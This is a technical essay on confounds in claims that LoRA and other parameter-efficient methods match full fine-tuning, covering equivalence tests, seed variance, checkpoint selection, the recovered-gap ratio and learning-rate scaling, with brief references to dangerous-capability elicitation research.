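# Confounds in claims that a parameter-efficient method matches full fine-tuning

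## Adapters, full fine-tuning and the inference to existing knowledge

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adapts a large language model to a task by training a small set of parameters and leaving the rest of the model fixed. Researchers often report that it does as well as training every weight. Some infer that, because so small a change was enough, the model must already have had the knowledge and training merely brought it out. This inference now appears in work on which dangerous skills a model may have without showing them. It depends on a comparison that is easy to get wrong and on an assumption about how much a small set of parameters can store.

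A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers adjust all of them so that the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Full fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, and every weight can still change. A fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, takes up about 350 gigabytes, and each new task needs another copy. Parameter-efficient methods freeze most of the weights and train a few original or added ones, typically under 1% of the total, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026).

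### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

The best-known of these methods is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds a trainable correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. A reduces an input of k numbers to r numbers, and B expands those to d numbers, which the model adds to W's output. The adapter therefore responds to only r combinations of the input and can change the output in only r independent directions.

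The constant α scales the correction, and dividing it by the rank r reduces the need to retune when the rank changes. Hu and colleagues point out that with Adam, the usual optimizer, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate (the size of each training step). A paper that reports only one of the two therefore omits part of the setting.

B starts at zero and A starts at random values, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. If both started at zero, training would stall, because each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor.

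A rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) parameters. GPT-3's hidden state has 12,288 dimensions, and a square matrix of that width holds about 151 million weights. A rank-1 adapter for it has 24,576 parameters, or 0.016% as many. A rank-8 adapter has 196,608, or 0.13%. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so rank-1 adapters on two such matrices in every layer have 4.7 million parameters in total.

### The claim of 2021

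That 4.7 million is the smaller of the two trainable-parameter counts at which Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of GPT-3. They trained adapters only on the attention matrices, which let each position in a text use information from other positions. The tasks were turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) and summarizing chats (SAMSum, scored by word overlap with a human summary).

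| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL, % | MultiNLI, % | SAMSum, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |
| Typical variation between runs | | ±0.5 | ±0.1 | ±0.2 |

The differences between the adapters and full fine-tuning are within the noise on WikiSQL, but the adapters clearly outperformed full fine-tuning on the other two tasks. Rank hardly mattered. With adapters on the query and value matrices, two of the four kinds of attention matrix, the WikiSQL score was 73.4 at rank 1 and 73.5 at rank 64. Placement mattered more, since rank 1 on the query matrices alone scored 68.8.

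Hu and colleagues also offered an early, cautious form of the inference to existing knowledge. In the 48th layer, they measured the pretrained query matrix's component in the directions that a rank-4 adapter had changed. The component was small, with a norm of 0.32 against 0.02 for random directions, and the adapter had amplified it about 21 times. They suggested that LoRA potentially amplifies features that pretraining had "learned but not emphasized". This is suggestive, but it concerns directions in a matrix, and nobody had shown that those directions encoded the skill. They also did not expect low rank to work for every task, and wrote that if the new task were in a language absent from pretraining, retraining the whole model could certainly beat a small adapter.

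### Elicitation and teaching

The foreign-language case is an example of teaching, in which training gives the model a skill or knowledge it lacked. Elicitation is training that brings out what the model already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and stresses how hard it is to see from outside the model. A model with a latent skill and a model without it can score the same before training, and both scores can rise with more data.

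With six worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MultiNLI, where guessing gives 33.3%. After fine-tuning, it scored about 90%. These scores don't show whether fine-tuning taught the model to judge if one sentence follows from another, or whether it could already do so and only needed to learn that this was the question.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) says that training elicits a capability when it makes more frequent a behaviour the model could already produce within a practical budget, and creates one when it brings new behaviour within reach. Li and Liu analyse training that rewards good answers while penalizing distance from the original model. At the optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to the old probability times exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of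 the penalty. An answer that was a thousand times less likely than another becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is higher by more than β ln 1000, or about 6.9β. Reweighting alone can therefore produce a large benchmark gain, so a gain by itself does not show whether training elicited or created the capability. Under this definition, the distinction also depends on the budget. A behaviour that appears once in ten thousand attempts is within reach for a laboratory that can draw and check ten thousand answers, but not for a user who tries ten times.

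For dangerous capabilities, the distinction matters in practice. Somebody with little data and money may be able to unlock a latent skill, as Donoway and colleagues argue, whereas teaching a missing one is harder, and the barrier is more predictable. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the same point about a model that "knows" how to do something dangerous but has not had the right prompt. A developer who only prompts the model may miss the capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, from 2024, recommends fine-tuning as a more robust way to elicit capabilities, and *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have elicited latent capabilities from models long after release. But if the fine-tuned model can do the dangerous thing, the evaluator still has to determine whether the original model could do it or whether fine-tuning taught it.

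The same question arises in weak-to-strong experiments, in which researchers train a strong model (the student) on a weaker model's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used this set-up as an analogy for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. They hoped the weak supervisor would only need to "elicit what the strong model already knows", which would let the student avoid some of its supervisor's mistakes. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, trained the strong model on the small model's predictions, and trained a second copy of the strong model on true labels as a ceiling. The score is the fraction of the performance gap between the weak model and the ceiling that the student closes. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, it was typically about half on language tasks, and nearly 80% when training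 included an added term that rewarded confident predictions. Research in this area continues, and Anthropic has released a test environment that uses the same score.

The ceiling model was trained on true labels and may have learned from them, so the ceiling may include more than "everything the strong model knows", which is how Burns and colleagues intuitively describe it. Some of their evidence does favour elicitation. For the largest models, putting five examples in a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks, without changing the weights. Their results with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, are harder to interpret. With true labels, a probe on the frozen model averaged 72%, against 82% for fine-tuning. After the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, a probe trained on true labels reached 78%. Either the weak labels made existing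 knowledge easier for the probe to extract, or they added knowledge. Burns and colleagues also warn that the pretraining text probably contained material similar to many of the tasks, which would make elicitation look easier than it will be for superhuman skills.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a two-layer network can learn a task efficiently from a weak teacher by drawing on its pretrained knowledge. Their proof assumes that pretraining has already located the small subspace containing the answer, so it explains how training could exploit latent knowledge but does not show whether any given language model has it.

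### Two premises and a conclusion

Adapters seem to offer a way out, because they limit how much training can add. The argument runs as follows.

1. The adapter matches full fine-tuning on the task.
2. The adapter was too small to have stored the skill.
3. So the skill was already in the model.

Current work uses versions of this inference. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* treats the number of parameters a model needs as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) looks for hidden behaviours by training a random fraction of the weights but, unlike the basic inference, also includes comparisons with control models.

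In this argument, full fine-tuning represents the most that training on this data could achieve, so an adapter that reaches the same score appears to have the whole skill. But the scores may match only because of the experimental set-up if one method had a poor learning rate or fewer training steps, or if the scores were too noisy to tell the methods apart.

Even a fair comparison does not settle the question of capacity. An adapter can be tiny relative to the model but large relative to the task. The 4.7-million-parameter adapter for GPT-3 occupies about 75 million bits at 16 bits per parameter. MultiNLI has some 392,000 training examples, each with one of three labels, so the labels carry at most 1.6 bits each, or about 620,000 bits in total. Training surely cannot make good use of all 16 bits of a parameter, but even at one bit per parameter, the adapter could store every label more than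 seven times over. Its size therefore gives no reason to think the skill came from pretraining. One may reasonably doubt that 620,000 bits of labels could teach a network to understand English from nothing, but that doubt concerns the data and applies equally to full fine-tuning.

A defender of the argument therefore needs an estimate of how much information the skill requires and how much the adapter can hold. To check whether the parameter count was a real constraint, Donoway and colleagues propose dividing the generalizable information gained in training, which they call excess description length, by the number of trained parameters.

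Even if both premises hold, "already in the model" can be a weaker claim than it sounds. The frozen weights may hold the ingredients of a skill, such as reading English and recognizing contradiction, while the adapter adds a missing step that combines them. Whether this counts as elicitation is partly a matter of definition, and for a safety evaluator the label may matter less than how difficult the step is to add.

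### Errors in both directions

An unfair comparison can mislead in opposite ways, depending on which method it handicaps.

If an evaluator gives LoRA a learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, or puts adapters on the wrong matrices, the adapter may fall short on a task it could have learned with a better setup. The evaluator may then wrongly conclude that the task needed large changes to the model and that the skill was new. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this is the more worrying error, because a skill that was easy to unlock is mistaken for one the model lacked. To avoid the learning-rate problem, the AI company Thinking Machines tried a range of rates for every condition in its 2025 experiments, *LoRA Without Regret*.

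A weakened full fine-tuning baseline can make an adapter look sufficient, because the adapter only has to match a score that full fine-tuning could have beaten. Some of the 2021 evidence may have this problem. For RoBERTa, a smaller language model from 2019, Hu and colleagues copied the full fine-tuning scores from earlier papers but searched over learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of training passes for LoRA. On the base version, LoRA averaged 87.2 across eight language tasks, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning. The entire lead came from one task, RTE, where LoRA scored 86.6 and full fine-tuning 78.7; on the other seven, LoRA was slightly behind on average. On the large version, LoRA led by 89.0 to 88.9, but it fell behind, at 88.6, when the researchers used a fixed batch size, shorter inputs and no prior training on a related task.

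Their GPT-3 comparison is sounder because they tuned the learning rate for every method on every dataset, and the value they chose for LoRA was 40 times higher than the one for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can represent any change that LoRA can, so when it scores two points lower than LoRA on MultiNLI, the cause must be in how training went. A method that trained only the model's bias terms, 14 million parameters, also beat full fine-tuning on MultiNLI, scoring 91.0. Restricting the update may have protected the model from overfitting, or the full fine-tuning run may not have reached the best score it could. We can't tell which, because each reported score is only the best validation result from a run.

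A poorly trained ceiling model also inflates weak-to-strong scores. If the weak model scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80, the student has recovered half the gap. If poor training had left the ceiling model at 75, the same student would have recovered two thirds.

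## What counts as a match: margins, seeds and the recovered gap

On WikiSQL in 2021, LoRA and full fine-tuning on GPT-3 scored closer together than repeated runs typically do, but that is not enough to call them a match. In an ordinary significance test, a researcher assumes that two methods are equally good and calculates how surprising the data would then be. A p-value above 0.05 means that the data would not be very surprising. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, the methods may be equal, or the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference. Treating "no significant difference" as a match therefore favors weak experiments, because running each method only two or three times is an easy way to get that result.

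Two results in *MoE-Sieve* (2026) have similar p-values but provide unequal evidence of a match. The paper compares applying LoRA to every expert (the sub-networks among which some models divide their work) with applying it to only the most used quarter of them, using eight seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The two versions differed by 0.08 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (p = 0.75), and by 0.30 points on Spider, a database-query task (p = 0.77). The GSM8K data rule out a difference of one point or more, but the Spider data do not rule out even a two-point difference, because the confidence interval runs from −2.04 to +2.64.

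### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher first fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The hypothesis to reject is now that the methods differ by δ or more. If d is the adapter's mean score minus full fine-tuning's, and SE is the standard error of d, the researcher calculates

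t₁ = (d + δ)/SE and t₂ = (d − δ)/SE

We can rule out that the adapter is worse by δ or more if t₁ is large enough, and that it is better by δ or more if t₂ is far enough below zero. The methods count as equivalent only if both tests reject at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for d lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

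An interval inside the margin means "equivalent", one wholly outside means "not equivalent", and one that crosses a boundary means "inconclusive". Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) used these three verdicts in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, with a two-point margin they had fixed before any run.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher sets a margin of one point and trains an adapter and the full model with five seeds each. Full fine-tuning averages 84.0 and the adapter 83.6, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0. An ordinary t-test gives p ≈ 0.55, and the researcher could easily report this as parity. But the standard error of the difference is √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.63, so the 90% interval is −0.4 ± 1.18, or −1.58 to +0.78. The interval crosses −1, so the result is inconclusive. With twenty seeds per method and the same means and spread, the interval would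 be −0.93 to +0.13, and the methods would be equivalent. If the adapter had averaged 82.2 over twenty seeds, the interval would be −2.33 to −1.27, and the methods would not be equivalent.

Two methods can also be both significantly different and equivalent. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, reanalysed 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, each fine-tuned at two learning rates. MultiNLI scores at the two rates differed by 0.40 points, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.52, which excludes zero but lies well within a one-point margin.

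Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. When nobody can name one, Lakens lets researchers use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. Neither rule quite suits the inference to existing knowledge, where it is more natural to set the margin relative to how much full fine-tuning gained. If full fine-tuning gained four points, a two-point margin could pass an adapter that gained only half as much. The margin should also limit how far the adapter can score above full fine-tuning. Someone choosing a cheaper method only needs to know that the adapter is not much worse, but an adapter that wins by several points suggests that the full model was badly trained.

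### How far seeds move a score

In a LoRA run, the seed sets the starting values of the matrix A and the order of the training examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. They would have needed about 11 seeds per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% probability, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both of which were beyond their budget. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

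Variation between seeds is a particular problem on small datasets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of about 4.3 points on RTE, a small test of the same kind as MultiNLI, and 3.6 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect.

For equivalence, Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs per method, n. If the methods are in truth exactly equal and the researcher wants an 80% chance of showing it,

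n ≥ 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ² ≈ 17(s/δ)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the margin quadruples the cost. For the BERT copies, s was 0.21 points on MultiNLI, 0.49 on SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) and 6.1 on RTE. With a one-point margin, the formula gives 3 runs per method on MultiNLI, which Knopov and Shvai raise to 5 because the approximation is unreliable below that. It gives 5 on SST-2 and 636 on RTE. Even a five-point margin on RTE takes 27. These copies differ in their pretraining seeds, but the variance stays within 20% of these values when the fine-tuning seed varies as well.

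LoRA's whole lead over full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base in 2021 came from RTE. A match would have been easier to show in the GPT-3 comparison on WikiSQL. If the reported variation of ±0.5 is a standard deviation, five or six runs per method would have given a good chance of showing a match within one point.

These counts are the best case. In another experiment that Knopov and Shvai analyse, 12 runs per method would be enough if the methods were equal, but 42 would be needed if the true difference were a little over half the margin. The original experiment used two runs per method, which gave it about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs to estimate s, but a pilot often underestimates it. In their simulations, researchers who used the pilot's estimate unadjusted showed equivalence in 60–66% of cases instead of the intended 80%. Using a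 cautious upper bound for s raised this to 78–80% but required about one and a half times as many runs.

A small pilot can also miss rare failures. One of the three Greek runs collapsed while the other two agreed closely. If one method fails like this in 5% of runs, five runs will usually contain no failure, and the methods can look equivalent when they are not.

### Choosing and scoring on the same data

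By 2022, several papers had reported that parameter-efficient methods equalled or beat full fine-tuning on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks. The organizers of both benchmarks keep the test answers secret and limit submissions, so researchers reported scores on the public development set instead. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, found that many researchers had also used that set to decide when to stop training. These researchers reported the score of whichever checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) did best on the development set, so the score included any luck that had helped that checkpoint come first.

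Chen and colleagues measured the effect of choosing checkpoints on the test data, using RTE, RoBERTa-base and 20 seeds per method. They split the development set in half and tested on the second half, but chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on either the first half or the second. Choosing on the test half raised full fine-tuning by 0.3 points, from 79.3 to 79.6, and LoRA by 2.6 points, from 75.1 to 77.7. This cut LoRA's deficit from 4.2 points to 1.9. Prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors that the model processes alongside the text, gained 9.4 points. Each half has about 139 questions, so one question is worth 0.7 points. The methods that gained more were probably those whose scores vary most during training, since they offer more scores that are high by chance to choose from.

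The criticism applies mainly to papers on prompt tuning and on bottleneck adapters, which are small layers inserted between a model's existing layers. Chen and colleagues say that the papers on LoRA and on BitFit, which trains only a model's bias terms, used a standard data split. But the GPT-3 scores in the LoRA paper were the best results on the validation set.

They then compared these four methods with full fine-tuning on 12 tasks. They held out a tenth of each training set to choose the checkpoint and tested on the original development set. They used 20 seeds for the eight smaller tasks and 10 for the four largest. The table gives average scores for three of the methods. The 90% intervals are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The one-point margin is only an illustration and was not fixed in advance.

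| Training examples | Method | Score | Full fine-tuning | Difference and 90% interval | Significance test by Chen and colleagues | Verdict at ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | LoRA | 70.64 | 62.72 | +7.92 (+5.55 to +10.29) | better | not equivalent |
| 1,000–10,000 | Bottleneck adapter | 79.44 | 79.79 | −0.35 (−0.82 to +0.12) | no difference | equivalent |
| 1,000–10,000 | BitFit | 79.01 | 79.79 | −0.78 (−1.71 to +0.15) | no difference | inconclusive |
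| 1,000–10,000 | LoRA | 77.88 | 79.79 | −1.91 (−2.77 to −1.05) | worse | not equivalent |
| Over 10,000 | Bottleneck adapter | 90.70 | 91.34 | −0.64 (−0.72 to −0.56) | worse | equivalent |
| Over 10,000 | LoRA | 90.64 | 91.34 | −0.70 (−0.83 to −0.57) | worse | equivalent |
| Over 10,000 | BitFit | 90.08 | 91.34 | −1.26 (−1.43 to −1.09) | worse | not equivalent |

LoRA averaged 80.3 over all 12 tasks and full fine-tuning 79.4, but the lead comes from the smallest datasets, where full fine-tuning largely failed. On COPA, where each question has two options, full fine-tuning scored 54.7, barely better than guessing. On WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, full fine-tuning and three of the four other methods scored exactly 63.46 in every run, as a model would if it gave the same answer to every question. Chen and colleagues found that full fine-tuning learned fastest and suggest that it overfitted.

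On the medium-sized tasks, the significance test put bottleneck adapters and BitFit in the same class, but only bottleneck adapters scored within a point of full fine-tuning. On the largest tasks, LoRA was significantly worse than full fine-tuning, by less than a point on average but by 1.4 points on QNLI, a task about whether a passage answers a question. The pattern was similar when Chen and colleagues cut larger tasks down to a fixed number of examples. LoRA led by 1.3 points at 500 examples and trailed by 1.1 at 5,000 and 0.8 at 50,000.

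Prefix tuning averaged below full fine-tuning in all three groups, but its best run out of 20 came close to full fine-tuning's best on most tasks. This may explain the earlier reports of parity, since several of those papers reported a single run.

Chen and colleagues tested one small model and made their own data splits, but later work has supported much of what they found. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Ding and colleagues on more than 100 tasks, in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning, close to the deficit on the medium-sized tasks. The Greek experiment shows that changing the seed can still move scores by several points in a far larger model. The explanation of the gap has changed, however, because one such deficit disappeared after Alderete and colleagues tuned both learning rates by the same search.

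### The recovered gap

A fixed margin in points ignores how much there was to learn. The recovered gap, a ratio like the weak-to-strong score, divides the adapter's gain by full fine-tuning's:

G = (S_adapter − S_start)/(S_full − S_start)

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the gap is recovered. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50%, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

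The ratio is stable only when full fine-tuning gains a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adapter scores 79.5 and full fine-tuning scores 80.0. The adapter has recovered 99% of the gap if the starting score was 40, but 50% if it was 79. With a starting score of 79 and the same adapter score, the ratio becomes 125% if another seed gives full fine-tuning 79.4, and −500% if full fine-tuning scores 78.9, slightly below the start.

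This happened in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which used the same kind of ratio for probes that read the truth from the activations of models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. On a dataset about authors, the floor and the ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the ratios for different probes ranged from −23.8 to +5.4.

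Mallen and colleagues average the scores before dividing, which helps when single runs have tiny gaps. If the adapter gains 0.5 points with each of two seeds, while full fine-tuning gains 1.9 with one and 0.1 with the other, the two ratios are 26% and 500%, and their average is 263%. Dividing the average gains instead gives 50%. Averaging first does not help on a task where the average gap is itself close to zero.

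The starting score also depends partly on how the researcher chooses to prompt the original model. The prompt can include no examples (zero-shot) or a few worked examples, and its template (the fixed wording around each question) can vary. In the following invented case, the adapter always scores 82 and full fine-tuning always scores 85.

| How the starting model is scored | Starting score | Recovered gap |
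|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40 | 93% |
| Zero-shot, different template | 55 | 90% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 70 | 80% |
| Five examples, different template | 80 | 40% |

Real shifts can be larger than these. Alderete and colleagues cite a finding that prompt format alone can change accuracy by up to 76 points when the prompt contains a few examples.

Much of a gap may come from the format of the answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for a final line in a set format. On mathematics, their fine-tuned Qwen model scored 83.3 and the original 92.9, an apparent loss of almost ten points. Among answers that contained the requested line, the scores were 95.8 and 96.0. The questions with properly formatted answers may have been easier, but most of the loss seems to have come from format. Format can also account for an apparent gain. If the original model does not answer in the format the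 scorer requires, an adapter that teaches only that format can recover most of the gap.

For a claim about what the model could already do, the fairest starting score comes from the strongest prompt the researcher can find, chosen on separate data. That choice leaves the smallest gap, which makes the ratio noisiest.

### A score, a ratio or a loss

An absolute score is easy to read and to set a margin for, but it doesn't show where the model started or which questions it got right. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly may differ on as many as 40 of them. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) makes the same point about attempts to undo the effect of test questions leaking into training data. If an attempt leaves half of the questions too easy for the model and the other half too hard by the same amount, the average is exactly right even though the difficulty of every question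 is still wrong.

The recovered gap is a percentage, so it doesn't show how many points the adapter still trails full fine-tuning by. An adapter that recovers 95% of a 40-point gain is two points short, which on a large task may be a clear and repeatable deficit.

Loss falls as a model gives more probability to the correct text, so it registers improvements too small to change any answer. But it averages over every word, including many that have nothing to do with the skill being tested. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, note that language models improve smoothly with scale while some specific capabilities appear suddenly, so two models with nearly equal losses may still differ on a particular task. It is also hard to say how large a difference in loss would matter. In *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with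 Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026), three seeds gave a 95% interval of −0.0114 to +0.0114 for the difference in loss between two ways of training adapters. That interval includes the 0.0043 difference found between the same methods on a smaller model, so the test could not distinguish equivalence from a difference of that size. A loss difference of 0.01 changes the probability of a typical word by about 1%, and whether that matters depends on the word.

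If a match is meant to show that the model already had the knowledge, the best of these options is probably an absolute score with a margin set as a fraction of full fine-tuning's gain. The number of runs needed depends heavily on that gain. Suppose the margin is 5% of the gain and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If full fine-tuning gains 40 points, the margin is 2 points and five runs per method are enough. If it gains 2 points, the margin is 0.1 points and the formula gives about 430 runs per method.

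## Learning rate: how an untuned step size decides the comparison

Running more seeds narrows the interval around the difference between two methods, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when one of them has a poor learning rate. The learning rate η scales how far the optimizer moves the parameters down the gradient at each training step. If η is too small, the run ends before the model has learned what it could, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot. In most published sweeps, LoRA's best learning rate is at least ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both handicaps at least one of them.

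### Why the two methods need different rates

Adam moves each parameter by roughly η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. In full fine-tuning the parameters are the weights themselves. In LoRA they are the entries of A and B, and a step that changes these by ΔA and ΔB changes the weights by

(α/r)(ΔB·A + B·ΔA + ΔB·ΔA)

B starts at zero, which makes A's gradient zero, so the first step changes only B. In the standard set-up that Thinking Machines used, α is 32 and the entries of A start at random between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of columns in the weight matrix. If k is 4,096, a typical entry of A is about 1/128. The first step of a rank-1 adapter then moves a typical weight by 32 × η × 1/128, a quarter as far as full fine-tuning would move it at the same learning rate η. The step is also limited in direction, because the adapter responds to only one random combination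 of the inputs.

As LoRA's matrix B grows, changes to its matrix A begin to affect the output, and the same learning rate η has a larger effect. By the end of Thinking Machines' longer runs, B could stretch an input more than A could. LoRA therefore starts slowly even when the nominal learning rate is constant. A short run spends a larger share of its steps in this slow phase and needs a higher rate to compensate.

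The rank r matters much less, because LoRA divides the product BA by r. This product is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A. All the pieces start from the same random distribution, so each has the same expected effect at the first step, and dividing by r turns their sum into an average. The expected first update is therefore the same at rank 1 as at rank 512. Early in training, Thinking Machines' learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers suspected a bug. In longer runs, the best learning rate varied with rank, but by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

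Some implementations scale the LoRA update by a constant instead of dividing by the rank r. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows that the best learning rate then falls as 1/√r, so moving from rank 4 to rank 64 requires a quarter of the learning rate. Anyone who raises the rank without lowering the learning rate may blame the rank for worse results that the step size caused.

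The curvature of the loss also sets an upper limit on the learning rate η. Suppose the loss along some direction is λx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A step of plain gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so it lands on the minimum when η = 1/λ and farther away than it started when η is above 2/λ. All directions share the same η, so the most sharply curved one sets the limit. The loss has lower curvature in the adapter's parameters when a change in those parameters moves the weights only a little, so the adapter can be trained with a larger η.

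Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, measured this curvature at the start of training for versions of LoRA that differ in how they initialize A and B. PiSSA, which initializes them from the strongest components of the weight matrix, had about ten times the curvature of ordinary LoRA and needed a learning rate ten times lower. Other versions had up to 100 times the curvature but needed a rate only about 18 times lower. Curvature is thus a rough guide to the usable rate, as expected, because the 2/λ limit assumes plain gradient descent and these runs did not use it. Lee and colleagues did not measure full fine-tuning.

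### How firm is the factor of ten?

For each of 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines trained both LoRA and full fine-tuning at a range of rates on Tulu 3, a dataset for instruction following. They then fitted a formula for the best rate:

best rate = c × M × (2000/width)^p

The multiplier M is 1 for full fine-tuning, and the fit gave 9.8 for LoRA. The exponent p differs between the two model families. Thinking Machines also allowed LoRA its own additional exponent, but the fit set it to zero, so the ratio between the two best learning rates did not depend on width. *SL hyperparams*, a page of Thinking Machines Lab's documentation, gives estimates of c = 5 × 10⁻⁵, M = 10, and p = 0.781 for Llama and 0.0775 for Qwen. For a Llama model of width 4,096, these give learning rates of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA. In runs of under about 100 steps, the best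 ratio was nearer 15, though Thinking Machines describes this evidence as preliminary.

They had no good explanation for the factor of ten. When they tried to derive it, they got a ratio of width/(2α), which at α = 32 is 64 for a width of 4,096 and 128 for a width of 8,192. Goel (2025) reconstructs the argument in *LoRA Training Dynamics*. An adapter of rank d/2 on a d × d matrix has as many parameters as the matrix, so one might treat it as equivalent to full fine-tuning. The adapter's output is multiplied by α/(d/2), so its learning rate must then be larger by the inverse, d/(2α). An earlier version of Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* recommended a ratio of 20 to 100 depending on model size, but the later version says about 10. The lab's function for computing the ratio, *get_lora_lr_over_full_finetune_lr*, accepts a model name and α but ignores both and returns 10.

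According to Goel, the best LoRA rate does not depend on width because A does not stay random for long. A random direction in a wide model overlaps very little with the gradient, so if A kept its initial direction, a wider model would need a far higher rate. But B's first step depends on the gradient projected onto A, and A's next step depends on B. Together these steps multiply A's row by I + ηGᵀG, where G is the gradient for the full matrix. Repeating them amplifies A's component in the direction where G is strongest. When Goel trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, A turned towards that direction within a few steps. Goel then started A in that direction in a rank-1 adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model, and the best LoRA rate was the same as full fine-tuning's. These runs lasted only 100 steps, and the argument does not explain the factor of 10.

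Chen, Villar and Hayou reach a different conclusion about width. A layer's output is a sum over its n inputs. If full fine-tuning moves every weight by η in a helpful direction, the output moves by about ηn, so the best rate should fall as 1/n. In ordinary LoRA with a multiplier of 1/r, a step moves A's output by about ηn, but B then multiplies that output, and after a few steps B is only of order η. The layer's output therefore moves by about η²n, so the best rate should fall as 1/√n. LoRA's best rate divided by full fine-tuning's would then grow as √n. If B starts random, A starts at zero and the multiplier is 1, B no longer shrinks the movement, and LoRA's best rate falls as 1/n, as in full fine-tuning. In their sweeps with this initialization, the two best rates were close for most models, although full fine-tuning's was slightly lower for RoBERTa-large.

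The theory and the sweeps disagree on whether the ratio changes with width, but the sweeps may not be precise enough to settle the matter. Llama's 1-billion-parameter model has a width of 2,048 and its 70-billion-parameter model 8,192, so under the theory the ratio only doubles between them. Chen, Villar and Hayou treat best rates within a factor of two of each other as agreeing. Their analysis also concerns the limit of very large width and rank, with one adapted layer, one training example and a fixed number of steps. It gives growth rates without constants, so it is compatible with a ratio of 10 or of 30 at any given width. But Thinking Machines' exponent of 0.0775 for Qwen is far from the 1 that the theory gives for full fine-tuning. Real models in a family differ in depth and pretraining as well as width, which may be enough to explain the gap.

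A newer fit does not fully agree with either of the earlier accounts. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best LoRA learning rate stayed at 10⁻³ from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters in two model families, and using that rate throughout raised the loss by less than 0.01. If full fine-tuning's best rate falls with width while LoRA's stays constant, the ratio of LoRA's rate to full fine-tuning's grows, as Chen, Villar and Hayou would expect, but LoRA's rate does not fall as they predict.

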